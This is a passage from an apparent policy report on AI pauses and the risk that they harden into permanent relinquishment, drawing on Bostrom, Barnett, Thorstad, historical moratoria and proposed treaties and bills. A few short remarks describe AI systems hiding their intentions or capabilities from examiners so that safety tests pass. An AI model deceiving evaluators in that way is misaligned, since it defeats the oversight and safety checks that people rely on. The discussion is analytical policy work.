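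Cremer and Kemp's evidence about public opinion is weaker. They cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, and a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of them men. Neither survey measured what most people think of a future without advanced AI. Cremer and Kemp also accept that an unrepresentative view can be true, and mainly object to relying on it alone.

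They propose dividing the subject into four parts. Extinction ethics would cover how bad human extinction is, and existential ethics would cover what kinds of society are good. Research on catastrophic risks and research on extinction risks would cover how likely those disasters are and what contributes to them. Permanent relinquishment would mostly belong to existential ethics, so its probability would no longer be added to the chance of extinction.

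Estimating the chance of extinction separately from the chance of a permanent ban would make arguments about a pause much clearer. Cremer and Kemp complain that journalists repeatedly report Ord's one-in-six estimate for existential catastrophe as a chance of extinction. Suppose a treaty lowered the chance of extinction by five percentage points and raised the chance of a permanent ban by five. Someone who tracked only the total chance of existential catastrophe would conclude the treaty had achieved nothing, but almost everyone else would want to know how each risk had changed.

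Bostrom anticipated some of this criticism. He quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who thought we owe some loyalty to the future of humanity as a shared project that includes the search for justice and knowledge, the arts, and our hopes for our grandchildren. That gives non-utilitarians a strong reason to prevent extinction but a weaker reason to regret relinquishment, since all of this could continue in a halted world. His stronger argument is that we may not yet know what is worth aiming for, and should therefore preserve our ability to find out and act on it. A permanent ban takes choices away from people whose values we cannot foresee, which is a loss even if technology is a poor measure of potential. Cremer and Kemp answer that we cannot tell which options are worth keeping without deciding what is valuable. They have a point, particularly since building advanced AI might close off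 other options just as firmly.

Even philosophers who find the concept of existential catastrophe useful disagree about how to define it. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers whether to define it by a loss of potential or by a loss of expected value. Suppose that advanced AI would have a 99% chance of killing everyone no matter when it was built. A permanent ban would destroy potential, so it would be an existential catastrophe by the first definition. But it could easily raise the expected value of the future, and then it would be a great success by the second.

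### If the future is short anyway

The enormous numbers behind the catastrophe verdict also depend on humanity lasting a long time. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad calculates what the future is worth if humanity probably won't last that long. His simplest model gives every century the same value *v* and the same risk of extinction *r*, which makes the expected value of the future *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. The whole future is then worth four centuries like this one if the risk is 20% per century, and nearly a thousand if it is 0.1%.

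High risk therefore reduces how much value relinquishment could lose. If advanced AI made every century ten times better but left the risk at 20% a century, the future would be worth forty present centuries with AI and four without it. Thorstad also considers a future in which value grows with the square of the number of centuries from now, so that the tenth century is worth a hundred times as much as this one and the hundredth ten thousand times as much. At 20% risk, that future is still worth only 180 present centuries. The total would be infinite if value grew by at least 25% every century forever, but he finds indefinite exponential growth implausible.

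But the *share* of value that relinquishment loses can still be large. Going from forty centuries' worth of value to four loses 90% of it, just as going from forty billion to four billion would. Thorstad gives us a reason to care less about relinquishment compared with, for example, lifting people out of poverty this century, but he does not show that relinquishment would be a smaller failure by the flourishing standard.

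Thorstad thinks that people who believe both that risk is high and that the future is astronomically valuable have one good way to reconcile these beliefs, which is to adopt the time of perils hypothesis. It holds that risk will be high for a few centuries and then fall to a very low level. He doubts that growing wisdom, growing wealth or the settlement of other planets would bring this about. A colony on Mars, for example, would help against asteroids but not much against an engineered pandemic or a hostile superintelligence, which worry pessimists far more. In a footnote, he sets aside the possibility that AI might end the dangerous period. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, had already suggested that arguments for the hypothesis that don't appeal to AI are too weak.

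That footnote matters more for relinquishment than the rest of the paper. If only advanced AI could bring the risk down, a permanent ban would leave humanity stuck in the dangerous period, and Thorstad's formula would become an argument against the ban. Readers discussed this in the comments on Riley Harris's summary of the paper (2023). Larks objected that AI is the main reason most people believe in the time of perils. Jeremy Gillen argued that advanced AI which did what people want should permanently reduce the other existential risks. titotal replied to Gillen that an AI which permanently cut the risk from 20% to 10% a century would raise the value of the future only from four centuries to nine. Wei Dai then asked what danger could persist at 10% a century for ever. He argued that a technologically mature civilisation could build defences against every known threat and would face no surprises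 from new technology, though he put the chance that the universe contains some threat without a workable defence at maybe 20%.

Wei Dai has the stronger argument, because even a small chance of lasting safety can account for most of the future's expected value. A 1% chance that advanced AI would cut the risk to 0.1% a century adds about ten centuries' worth of value, more than twice the value of the entire future if the risk stays at 20% a century. The argument assumes AI that does what people want, and it is weaker if a world that halted AI could become safe in some other way.

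### Weighing views when nobody knows which is right

None of these disagreements has an obvious resolution. *Population axiology* (Greaves, 2017) surveys theories about how to compare populations of different sizes and finds serious objections to all of them. Some objections are unavoidable, because mathematical proofs show that no theory can satisfy every principle on certain lists of plausible ones. A sensible person will therefore have some confidence in several views.

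Whether relinquishment counts as a catastrophe can depend on how confident we are in the expansive view. Suppose a halted world becomes a common-sense utopia, and call this a catastrophe if it achieves less than a tenth of the value of the best future. Suppose also that we divide our confidence between two views, and that extinction is worth 0 and the best future is worth 1 on both. The utopia is worth 0.0001 on the expansive view and 0.8 on the other. Its average value, weighted by our confidence in each view, falls below a tenth only if we are more than about 87% confident in the expansive view.

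Now suppose we change only the exchange rate between the two views, so that the utopia is worth the same on both. The best future is then worth 8,000 times as much on the expansive view as on the bounded one, and less than 0.1% confidence in the expansive view is enough to make relinquishment a catastrophe.

Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, show that this happens quite generally. Suppose we multiply what is at stake on each theory by our confidence in that theory and add up the results. As the number of lives at stake grows, this method leads us towards the options favoured by the total view and critical-level views, even if we think those views are probably wrong. Cremer and Kemp consider this an objection to the method.

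It seems unfair for a theory to gain influence simply because more is at stake if it is true. We could try to prevent this by making the gap between the worst and best feasible futures the same size on every view, but Moorhouse and MacAskill have a good objection. Around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realise that the part of the universe we could affect was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. Under the equal-gap rule, this discovery would have cut the unbounded view's weight to less than a billionth of what it had been when comparing options of a known size. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it more plausible to equalise how widely outcomes typically vary in value on each view, or to compare the views in pairs and look for things they agree about. Either way, the unbounded view still has the most influence over choices between good futures.

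The possibility of bad futures complicates this. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare two options that closely resemble a ban on AI and a gamble on it. The safer option offers a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, with a 5% chance each of a near-best future and extinction. The riskier one offers a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. They divide their confidence equally between three views: one that sets no limit on how good or bad a future can be, one that limits both, and one that limits only how good it can be. If the views are scaled so that the gap in value between extinction and the best future is the same on all three, the riskier option is far worse than extinction, because dystopia is so bad on the third view. If they are scaled to have the same typical variation in value, the two options are close, with the safer one slightly ahead.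 Comparing the views in pairs puts the riskier option well ahead.

Weighing moral views by their stakes therefore does not always strengthen the case against relinquishment, and could even favour a permanent ban. It gives the most influence to whichever view assigns the most extreme values, and a suffering-focused view can assign more extreme values than an expansive one. The two kinds of view that Greaves and Ord find gaining influence, total and critical-level views, can also disagree with each other. A future full of happy but very short-lived digital beings could be wonderful on the total view and worse than nothing on a critical-level view.

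## How a temporary pause can become permanent

Few people campaign for a permanent ban on advanced AI, so any such ban would probably start as a milder measure. Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* describes three ways governments could end up with an indefinite pause.

### Barnett's three routes

Governments could write an indefinite ban into law because people fear AI in general, much as many countries have banned human cloning. They could also impose a short halt and then extend it. Barnett's example is Germany, which announced a three-month nuclear moratorium after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and went on to phase out nuclear power. Or they could leave AI legal but regulate it so strictly that nobody can build it. Barnett compares this with nuclear power in the United States, where companies may still build reactors but capacity has been essentially flat since 1990,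 partly because regulators can keep adding requirements with no obvious limit.

The German case is an example of hardening, in which a pause meant to be temporary becomes permanent. Hardening would be more difficult to notice under strict regulation, because no one would have to vote for an extension by a set date. A licensing office could delay advanced AI for a century by asking for one more study every year, while everyone involved believed that approval was close.

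In 2023, Barnett put the chance of an indefinite pause at between 10% and 50%. His estimate covers legal restrictions that have no fixed, predictable end date and that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years compared with a world that leaves developers alone. The delay could last twelve years or a thousand. He discussed permanent bans separately and did not consider them "particularly plausible".

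*Bostrom Goes Unheard* gives a lower estimate for an outcome closer to permanence, in which the world stops AI indefinitely. It puts the chance of this at more than 1%, and below 10% assuming that advanced AI is not very hard to build and that civilisation survives the next few decades. Both estimates are personal judgements, and both could be right, since most pauses that last more than ten years might still end.

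### What it takes for a pause never to end

A pause will end sooner or later if the chance of lifting it stays the same every year. At 5% a year, the pause has about a 0.6% chance of lasting a century. Permanence is a serious possibility only if the yearly chance keeps falling. If it starts at 5% and falls steadily, halving every twenty years, the pause has nearly a one-in-four chance of never ending. The obstacles to lifting a pause that matter most are therefore those that grow over time.

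Some policies seem to become harder to remove as they age. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* cites a 2023 preprint by Zach Freitas-Groff, who tracked more than 800 policies that American states had put to close referendums since 1900. A policy that narrowly passed was over 40 percentage points more likely to be in force 20, 40 or 100 years later than one that narrowly failed. The gap shrinks over the first few decades and then levels off.

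This is better evidence than a list of famous bans, because nobody picked the policies for how long they lasted, and chance largely decides which side wins a very close vote. But a state usually gives up little by keeping an old law, while a country that kept a ban on advanced AI might be giving up enormous wealth, which would give it a much stronger reason to reconsider.

### Why each government might extend it

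Governments that impose a pause will probably require developers to show that their systems are safe before it ends. Barnett knows of no way to strictly prove this. Many people worry that an AI could hide its intentions even under close examination, and if so, good behaviour during tests would prove little. Barnett doubts that developers could meet a standard of proof within decades, or perhaps even centuries, without an incredible breakthrough in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI systems. If they couldn't, the pause would continue by default.

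Whether a pause ends depends largely on how strong the evidence of safety has to be. Drug regulators keep every new medicine off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe and effective enough, but they approve many medicines without strict proof. One reader of Barnett's essay thought a pause of several decades would be worthwhile even for only a 20% chance of becoming 80% sure of safety. But being 80% sure leaves a one-in-five chance of being wrong, and a government that could wait another year would be strongly tempted to do so. Another reader wanted to permanently restrict any system that was not "pretty rigorously provably safe". If that became the legal standard, Barnett's worry would be justified.

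Safety research during the pause should make the test easier to pass, so the test should become less likely to make the pause permanent over time. This may not happen if the pause comes too early. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest once researchers can study a system capable of doing what people fear. If the pause prevented anyone from building such a system, researchers would have to study weaker ones, and regulators could reasonably doubt whether the results would apply to more capable systems.

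Even a government that trusted the evidence might keep putting off the decision. Bostrom compares this with someone who has resolved to go for a swim but keeps hesitating at the edge of cold water. People often care far more about a risk or discomfort they face now than about the same one later, so when the launch date arrives they postpone it, and they do the same on the next date. Repeated delay could also happen without any individual being inconsistent. If the people in charge were always healthy and middle-aged, they might each prefer to wait a few decades for a safer launch. By then a new group of healthy, middle-aged people would be in charge and would want to wait too. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent such delays, but he worries about them more if one dominant developer or an international body controls the timing.

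### The fear of a sudden jump

Chips would probably keep improving during a pause, unless the rules stopped that too. According to Barnett, the price of computing has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. If it halved every two and a half years, a developer who resumed work after ten years could buy 16 times as much compute for the same money, and after thirty years about 4,000 times as much. The gap between the compute developers have used and the compute they could use is called a hardware overhang. Once the pause ended, they could almost overnight build systems far more advanced than any that people had tested or learned to live with. Barnett thinks that governments would anticipate this and might extend the pause repeatedly, or lift it only very slowly. If he is right, governments would become more afraid to lift the pause the longer it lasted.

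There is little historical evidence for such jumps. AI Impacts searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for a pause that had an outside cause and was followed by rapid catch-up, and found no good example. The closest was the land speed record, which rose little between 1939 and 1963. War interrupted racing, and private buyers could not easily get jet engines until after 1958. Once a jet-powered car broke the record, speeds rose extremely fast for two years but did not quite return to the earlier trend.

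AI Impacts suggests several reasons why overhangs are rare. One is that AI developers buy a large share of some kinds of chip, so a pause would also slow chip progress. A reader objected that AI may be unusual, because compute may limit it more than design does, and compute will keep getting cheaper anyway. Another suggested reason is that governments rarely lift bans completely, which is less reassuring for anyone worried about permanence. If that explanation is right, overhangs seldom cause trouble because most bans have already become permanent for other reasons.

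A government can hesitate to lift a pause simply because it believes an overhang might exist, even if none does. An overhang is a reason to lift a pause gradually rather than keep it forever, but a nervous government may find it easier to do nothing.

### New supporters and new habits

A pause changes the balance of power between its supporters and opponents. AI Impacts points out that the coalition that won a temporary ban will still exist when the ban is due to expire, and by then it will be defending the status quo. The industry that opposed the ban will probably have less money and influence, because investors will have moved elsewhere and students will have chosen other careers. AI Impacts cites George W. Bush's tax cuts, which were due to expire after ten years. In 2013 Congress made them permanent for people earning less than $400,000 a year.

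Barnett adds that people with different motives, such as workers who fear for their jobs or people who like things as they are, could take over the ban. Proof that AI is safe would not win them over. A union that supported the pause to protect its members would have at least as much reason to oppose safe AI as unsafe AI, because employers would be more willing to replace people with machines they trusted.

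But the AI industry might not shrink as much as this argument requires. If a pause stopped only the training of stronger models, companies could go on selling the ones they already had, and they would keep the money and the motive to lobby to end the pause. Some, though, might come to like a rule that kept new competitors out.

A pause that lasted for generations might need little active support. Barnett imagines a stable global regime under which people come, over centuries, to see technological stasis as natural and desirable. He also uses East Germany to show how long a political culture can outlast the system that formed it, since people there are still more likely than West Germans to vote for socialist politicians. But East Germans who had grown up under communism also helped bring it down after forty years, which counts against his argument. Habit can preserve a rule that people hardly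 think about, but it may be less able to preserve one that denies them something they can see and want.

Barnett doubts that a ban could become permanent, mainly because he thinks enforcing one for more than a few decades would probably require a worldwide police state. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* disputes the claim that stopping AI for a long time would probably lead to death or dystopia. If the paper is right, a long pause would be much less frightening but also more likely to last, because a world that got along tolerably well without advanced AI would face no crisis that forced it to reconsider.

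### What happened to earlier moratoria

Barnett sorts past moratoria into those that governments or scientists soon lifted and those that became indefinite bans. The table includes his main cases. It also includes American Prohibition, which AI Impacts discusses, and a halt to offshore drilling, which is a useful comparison with Germany's nuclear moratorium.

| Halt | Start | Intended length | Outcome |
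|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol, United States | 1920 | Permanent | Repeal in 1933 |
| Nuclear tests by the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union | 1958 | One year at first | Soviet tests resumed in 1961 and American tests soon after |
| Nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | 1963 | Unlimited, by treaty | Still in force, but the treaty allowed underground tests |
| Some recombinant DNA experiments | 1974 | Until scientists could meet to assess the risks | Replaced by guidelines after a conference in 1975 |
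| New nuclear plants, United States | No formal halt | None | Capacity roughly flat since 1990, though a few reactors have opened |
| Human cloning | From the 1990s, country by country | Mostly no end date | Bans remain in many countries |
| Deepwater drilling, United States | May 2010 | Six months | Lifted early, in October 2010 |
| Older nuclear reactors, Germany | March 2011 | Three months | A full phase-out, with the last reactors closing in 2023 |
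| Some home genetic tests, United States | 2013 | Until the regulator authorised them | Partial return from 2015 |
| Federal funding for some gain-of-function research | 2014 | Until the government had a new policy | Lifted in 2017 with extra review, but a 2025 order suspended some funding again |
| Trials of heritable embryo editing, United States | December 2015 | One budget year | Repeatedly renewed by Congress |

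Recombinant DNA research combines genetic material from different organisms, and gain-of-function research can make a germ more dangerous or easier to spread.

There is less evidence that temporary pauses become permanent than Barnett's two groups suggest. Most of the long-lasting bans on cloning never had an end date, and neither did the 1963 test ban treaty, so their survival is little evidence of what happens to pauses. The 1958 moratorium had already collapsed by the time of the treaty, though Barnett presents the treaty as the moment when the moratorium became law. The treaty was a separate agreement, and it was less restrictive because its members could keep testing bombs underground.

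Germany is the most striking example of a pause becoming permanent, but its moratorium did not create the wish to abandon nuclear power. The country had passed a phase-out law in 2002. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' operating lives in 2010, and the moratorium suspended that extension. When the three months ended, a strong anti-nuclear movement and an old phase-out plan were already in place. The American drilling halt also followed an accident, the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill, but many people on the Gulf coast depended on the industry for work, and their politicians pressed for drilling to resume. A pause on AI might become permanent if a large movement already wanted a lasting ban, but it might be lifted if enough voters expected to earn their living from AI.

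The US ban on trials of heritable embryo editing fits Barnett's argument more closely. Congress imposed it in a one-year budget law, with a clause that stops the drug regulator from considering applications for such trials. Congress could have dropped the clause at each renewal, but few patients or companies stood to gain much from a fight over it. Even a ban with strong moral support can be partly lifted, though. In 2015, Britain's Parliament made an exception to its own ban on altered embryos so that doctors could use donor mitochondria to prevent some inherited diseases.

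The economist Robin Hanson reads history more pessimistically. In *This Time Is Always Different*, he writes that nobody has seen a committee use its power to delay a big change until the change seemed good, and then allow it. He argues that such committees have typically blocked change indefinitely, and that when a blocked change later went ahead, outside forces were responsible. Nuclear energy is his classic example.

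The 1974 halt to recombinant DNA experiments is a partial counterexample. The scientists who called for it met the following year and let most of the work resume, and genetic engineering became a large industry. But the halt was voluntary and lasted only months, so it resembles a company's decision to stop more than a treaty with inspectors. AI Impacts also notes that rules on recombinant DNA are still stricter than before the halt, even though regulators have relaxed some of the original guidelines.

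### What the record can tell us about AI

Six of the halts in the table began with a limited purpose or period, and no rival caused them to collapse: recombinant DNA, drilling, German reactors, genetic tests, gain-of-function research and embryo editing. Two of the six hardened. Even if these were a random sample of all such pauses, the true rate of hardening could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 78%. The sample isn't random, because people choose examples they remember or that help their argument.

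Forgotten cases may make lasting restraint look either rarer or more common than it is. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues that we underestimate how often people have given up promising technologies, because dangerous new weapons are memorable and unbuilt ones end up in footnotes. He finds that states abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they considered or began, and that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons. These cases suggest that lasting restraint is possible, but few of them started as pauses. Short pauses are just as easy to forget, and leaving them out makes it seem that pauses become permanent more often than they do.

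AI also differs from nearly everything in the table because so much money is involved. A commenter on *Efficacy of AI Activism* warns against drawing lessons from restrictions on nuclear power and genetically modified crops, since no opponent of those restrictions had a lobbying budget of potentially tens of billions of dollars, and thinks AI is more like the railways. Maas similarly finds that developers gave up technologies more readily when development took a long time, the payoff was uncertain and they had nothing profitable to sell along the way. AI companies can sell each new model while they work on the next one.

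The table fits this view, though loosely. The American bans on alcohol and deepwater drilling cut off a great deal of money, and both ended. By contrast, hardly anyone makes a living from cloning human babies. The states that stopped testing bombs in the atmosphere could test them underground, and a country without nuclear power can buy coal, gas, wind turbines or solar panels. Advanced AI has no obvious substitute. The incentives to develop it are therefore a reason to expect shorter pauses than the record suggests, provided that companies and governments remain free to act on them.

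### Bostrom's list and the replies

Bostrom's 2026 paper lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could go wrong, the last of which is hardening. The list is in a section called "Theory of second best", where he argues that nobody can directly set the date of superintelligence, and that people who try to improve the timing may make it worse.

A campaign for a pause could do harm even if it failed. If governments ignored the warnings and no catastrophe happened, people might stop listening to the campaigners. The campaign might draw attention to the strategic value of AI and so intensify the race between countries. AI companies might unite against criticism, play down the risks and sideline safety researchers. Some campaigners might become violent, and public debate could become so polarised that institutions could no longer pass careful safety policies.

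Governments could also impose a pause that did not work. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause later, when a pause would help. Bad rules might create paperwork without reducing the dangers. Developers might move to less cooperative countries or hide their work, and an exemption for national security could push development into secret military projects. Countries that signed an agreement could cheat, or come into conflict over accusations of cheating.

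Some of the dangers on the list arise even if the pause holds. It might cause a recession and make people see the world as a fight over limited resources. It would leave humanity exposed for longer to existing AI and to other threats that more advanced AI might have reduced. Enforcing it could move the world towards totalitarianism. An overhang might build up and cause an explosive advance once the pause ended, or advanced AI might eventually run on consumer hardware that nobody could govern. The pause might also become a permanent ban, or governments might extend it indefinitely without making that official.

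A single pause could not have all of these outcomes. If some countries cheat successfully, they will probably build advanced AI, and then the relinquishment won't be permanent. The more effectively a pause stops countries from building advanced AI, the more its supporters have to worry about whether it will ever end.

Some supporters of a pause reject most of the list. Olle Häggström, in *Full Speed Ahead*, treats Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. This is a little unfair to Bostrom, who says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He favours moving quickly towards advanced AI and then being ready to pause briefly before developers deploy it fully. He also accepts that even an unsuccessful campaign for a pause could help, for instance by increasing funding for safety research.

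One supporter of a pause answered the list point by point. The supporter argued that a pause might have been too early in 2023 but would hardly be too early in 2026. Evasion and cheating would mean that campaigners had failed to get a real pause, not that racing ahead was safer. The supporter also argued that the economy grew before advanced AI existed, and that nobody has shown that more powerful AI would reduce other dangers rather than add to them. On enforcement, the supporter's answer was that the world already controls nuclear material and chemical weapons without global tyranny, and that large data centres are currently no harder to control.

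The critic's answer on economics is fairly convincing, at least for a pause that leaves existing AI in use. The point about evasion is weaker, because a government has to consider the likely results of trying to impose a pause, including failure.

The same critic argued that a successful pause would prevent an overhang by stopping progress in hardware and algorithms and making it taboo. It would, but a taboo is one of the things most likely to make a pause permanent. People who had learned to see AI research as shameful would not easily change their minds because a committee declared it safe. The critic also responded to the concern that a pause could become permanent, saying that no realistic global pause would have a fixed length and that governments would lift it once there was a worldwide consensus that AI was safe or that the risk was worth taking. That is a sensible aim, but if consensus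 requires every major power to agree, any one of them could keep the pause going.

A reader of Barnett's essay replied differently, arguing that most of the benefit of pushing for a pause comes from outcomes other than an indefinite pause. Supporters might get a short pause or stricter safety rules, so they could reasonably accept a small risk that a pause becomes permanent. Barnett answered that people should be suspicious of any argument that they should campaign for something bad in the hope of getting something else.

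### Which pauses are most likely to harden

The risk that a pause becomes permanent depends heavily on who imposes it. A leading company could pause and use up its lead over competitors. Bostrom thinks this is unlikely to lead to permanent relinquishment, because the pause serves no purpose once a competitor catches up. But such a pause may not last long, since he estimates that the current leader is a few months ahead.

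A national government could sustain a pause for longer. Bostrom thinks a pause would be less likely to become permanent if officials introduced it as a practical measure than if a mass movement had made the idea of superintelligence shameful. Public anger could therefore win campaigners a pause, but it might also prevent anyone from ending it later.

An international prohibition carries the greatest risk of becoming permanent. If it covered every country and inspectors enforced it well, AI development could not continue anywhere, and no competitor's progress might force the others to reconsider. Bostrom suggests that a more limited agreement could avoid some of this danger. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced and close to building dangerous systems, the two governments could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that the biggest AI centres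 were idle.

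## How a pause can be written so that it ends

Whoever drafts a pause has to decide whether it ends unless someone renews it or continues unless someone lifts it. This default may matter more than anything else in the text, because when governments are nervous or people have grown used to a pause, it mostly continues through inaction.

### Expiry dates and renewal votes

The simplest safeguard is a sunset clause, which ends a law on a date that legislators choose when they pass it. Nobody has to produce evidence for the pause to end, and its weakness is that it ends even if AI is no safer. Astral Codex Ten reports that the organisers of the 2023 debate could not find anyone to argue for a simple six-month pause. Most people thought the companies would need longer than that just to prepare their next big training run, so the pause might expire without having stopped anything. The 2023 open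 letter called for a pause of "at least 6 months", which sets a minimum but no maximum, so it did not contain a sunset clause.

A law can also lapse on a fixed date unless the legislature votes to renew it. Legislators can then consider the latest evidence, though they don't have to. A deadlocked legislature might let the pause lapse just as AI became dangerous. Renewal might also become a formality, as seems to have happened with the American ban on trials of heritable embryo editing.

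The treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted at MIRI, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), has a sunset clause for emergency changes to its limits on AI. The head of the treaty's technical body could make such changes immediately, but they would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved them. The Council would initially consist of the United States and China, and both would have to agree. But the halt itself is of "unlimited duration", and amending the treaty to end it would also require both powers to agree. Scher and colleagues consider this a strength because it protects the agreement from short-term pressure to weaken it.

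A hypothetical example shows how much the default matters. Suppose that each of the two governments independently has a 50% chance of wanting the halt to end. The halt then has a 25% chance of ending if both must agree to lift it, and a 75% chance if both must agree to renew it. With five governments on the Council, each still at 50%, the chances are about 3% and 97%. Real governments would influence one another, which would narrow the gap.

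This doesn't mean every pause should lapse by default. The 97% applies just as much if nobody has learned to make AI safe. Automatic expiry makes most sense when ending a rule early would do limited harm, as with a ban on one line of research. If supporters of a worldwide halt are right about the danger, it would be reckless to let the halt expire automatically.

### Exit conditions

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that is "not lifted before" two conditions are met. Scientists must broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and there must be "strong public buy-in".

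"Not lifted before" makes both conditions necessary but not sufficient, so a government could meet them and still keep the ban. The statement also doesn't specify who would judge whether they had been met, or by what measure. A regular survey of researchers could measure consensus. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that AI able to outperform humans at everything would turn out extremely badly. A law could require that share to fall below, say, 5%. But someone would have to decide who counts as a researcher, and after decades of prohibition, few researchers might have worked on advanced systems.

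Public support is easier to measure, if pollsters ask the right question. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger thezvi, reports the institute's polling, in which 64% agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo. The 64% may include both people who would welcome superintelligence once scientists trusted it and people who would never accept it, and only the first group could provide the buy-in.

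The MIRI draft comes with a longer list. Scher and colleagues intend the halt to last "until the conditions surrounding AI development are no longer catastrophically dangerous". They suggest four conditions for lifting it:

- a strong field of alignment research (work on making AI pursue the goals people intend), with years of success behind it
- an established consensus that the methods work on superintelligence
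- strong controls on misuse and proliferation
- a cautious development project under worldwide monitoring

World leaders might add requirements on unemployment, the concentration of power and geopolitical instability. The explanatory paper says only that the conditions for ending the pause "may include" these things, and the treaty's articles contain no exit condition.

Every added condition makes the pause more likely to become permanent. If each of the four conditions independently had an 80% chance of being met within thirty years, the chance of meeting all four would be 41%. Adding the three extra requirements, at the same odds, would lower it to 21%. Each requirement is reasonable by itself, but a society can still work on unemployment after a restart. A drafter who wants the pause to end should include only problems that could not be fixed afterwards.

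### Two American bills

Legislators can avoid defining what counts as safe by making the end of a pause depend on laws they pass themselves. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to stop the construction and upgrading of large AI data centres. The draft text (U.S. Senate, 2026) quotes both the 2023 letter and the institute's statement but sets different conditions for ending the halt. According to congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), construction could resume once Congress had passed laws on federal safety review, worker protection, community approval, and environmental and utility safeguards. Congress could pass all of these in a month without anyone learning more about how to control AI. An opponent of AI could also prolong the moratorium for years by blocking only the worker protection law.

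Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (September 2026) combined a pause with a permanent ban. The bill would pause what it defines as advanced AI development until a new federal agency was "up and running" and had set clear rules and procedures for reviewing models. A government could meet that condition within a few years if it wanted to, but the pause might then continue in the form of strict licensing. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it to the public.

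The bill's ban on superintelligence has no exit condition. It also covers more than superintelligence, because it applies to systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. It would rule out much of what this report calls advanced AI. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking a similar ban everywhere. If that effort succeeded and nobody ever repealed the bans, the result would be permanent relinquishment.

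Some supporters of the bill seem to want a less permanent ban. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and a later Congress could repeal it if it did. But someone who wants a temporary ban would do better to make the law itself temporary than to rely on a future majority to repeal it.

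### Pauses that start and stop with tests

Several people in the 2023 debate wanted a conditional pause, which begins only when AI becomes dangerous enough. In Astral Codex Ten's account of the "surgical" version, the leading laboratory pauses at that point and resumes just before its rivals catch up. If China were two years behind, the ideal pause would last slightly less than two years. The laboratory or its government decides when to pause and when to resume, using tests of its own models and estimates of the rival's progress, and it could easily be wrong about both. Such a pause may well end before anyone has solved the safety problem.

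David Manheim's version gives the decision to a regulator, which might test whether a new model can hack computers or spread copies of itself. According to Astral Codex Ten, regulators usually err by blocking too much, as in drug approval, which keeps medicines fairly safe but lets few new ones through. If an AI deceived its examiners, the regulator would make the opposite error and approve a model it should have blocked.

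Tests are better grounds for starting a pause than for ending one. A model that breaks into a computer during a test clearly has that ability, but when a model fails, it may lack the ability, it may be hiding it, or the examiners may not have found the right prompt. The MIRI draft uses tests to start a pause. Its technical body could stop a training run that showed worrying capabilities or behaviour "until it deems it safe" to continue.

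The AI Kill Switch Act, which two House members introduced in July 2026, also concentrates on stopping. Ted Lieu's office explained in *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) that the Homeland Security Department could order emergency action against a system that might cause catastrophic harm, after consulting the Commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Although security officials are a sensible choice to order an emergency stop, they may be a poor choice to decide when to resume, because people would blame them for a disaster but hardly ever for a cure that arrived ten years late.

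### Who reviews the pause

A review body can weigh evidence that no drafter foresaw. In the MIRI draft, this body is the Executive Council. Every party could attend the review conference held every three years, but only the Council could amend the treaty. The conference is meant to check whether the treaty is achieving its purposes, which delegates could do without asking whether the world still needs the halt.

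The two powers might also disagree for reasons unrelated to AI. If China wanted to resume and the United States did not, the United States could demand trade concessions in return for its consent. China could not practically restart by withdrawing, because a departing state loses its large chip clusters.

A deadline for the reviewers might help. A 2025 Senate bill on AI testing, reproduced on congress.wiki, would require a cabinet secretary to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent oversight within 360 days. A pause law could require its review body to recommend continuing, relaxing or ending the halt by a set date, and to publish its reasons. The body could still be too cautious, but it would have to defend that publicly. This seems a better safeguard for a worldwide halt than automatic expiry, because a missed vote would not restart AI development.

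### Could anything meet a 99.9% standard?

Suppose a treaty allows a new system only when its judges are 99.9% confident that it won't cause a catastrophe. That demand is plausible, since Scher and colleagues call a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable and point out that society already takes strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. This standard allows a 0.1% risk, which is a hundredth of 10%.

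Ordinary testing would take too many tests to show that a widely used system is safe enough when a single failure would be catastrophic. A system that fails a fraction *p* of the time has a (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of passing *n* independent tests in a row. To reject that failure rate with 99.9% confidence, the examiners need this chance to be below 0.001, which takes about 6.9/*p* tests. For a failure rate of one in a thousand, about 6,900 faultless tests are enough. But if people will use the system for a billion tasks, keeping the total risk of catastrophe to 0.1% requires a failure rate below one in a trillion, and showing that takes about seven trillion faultless tests.

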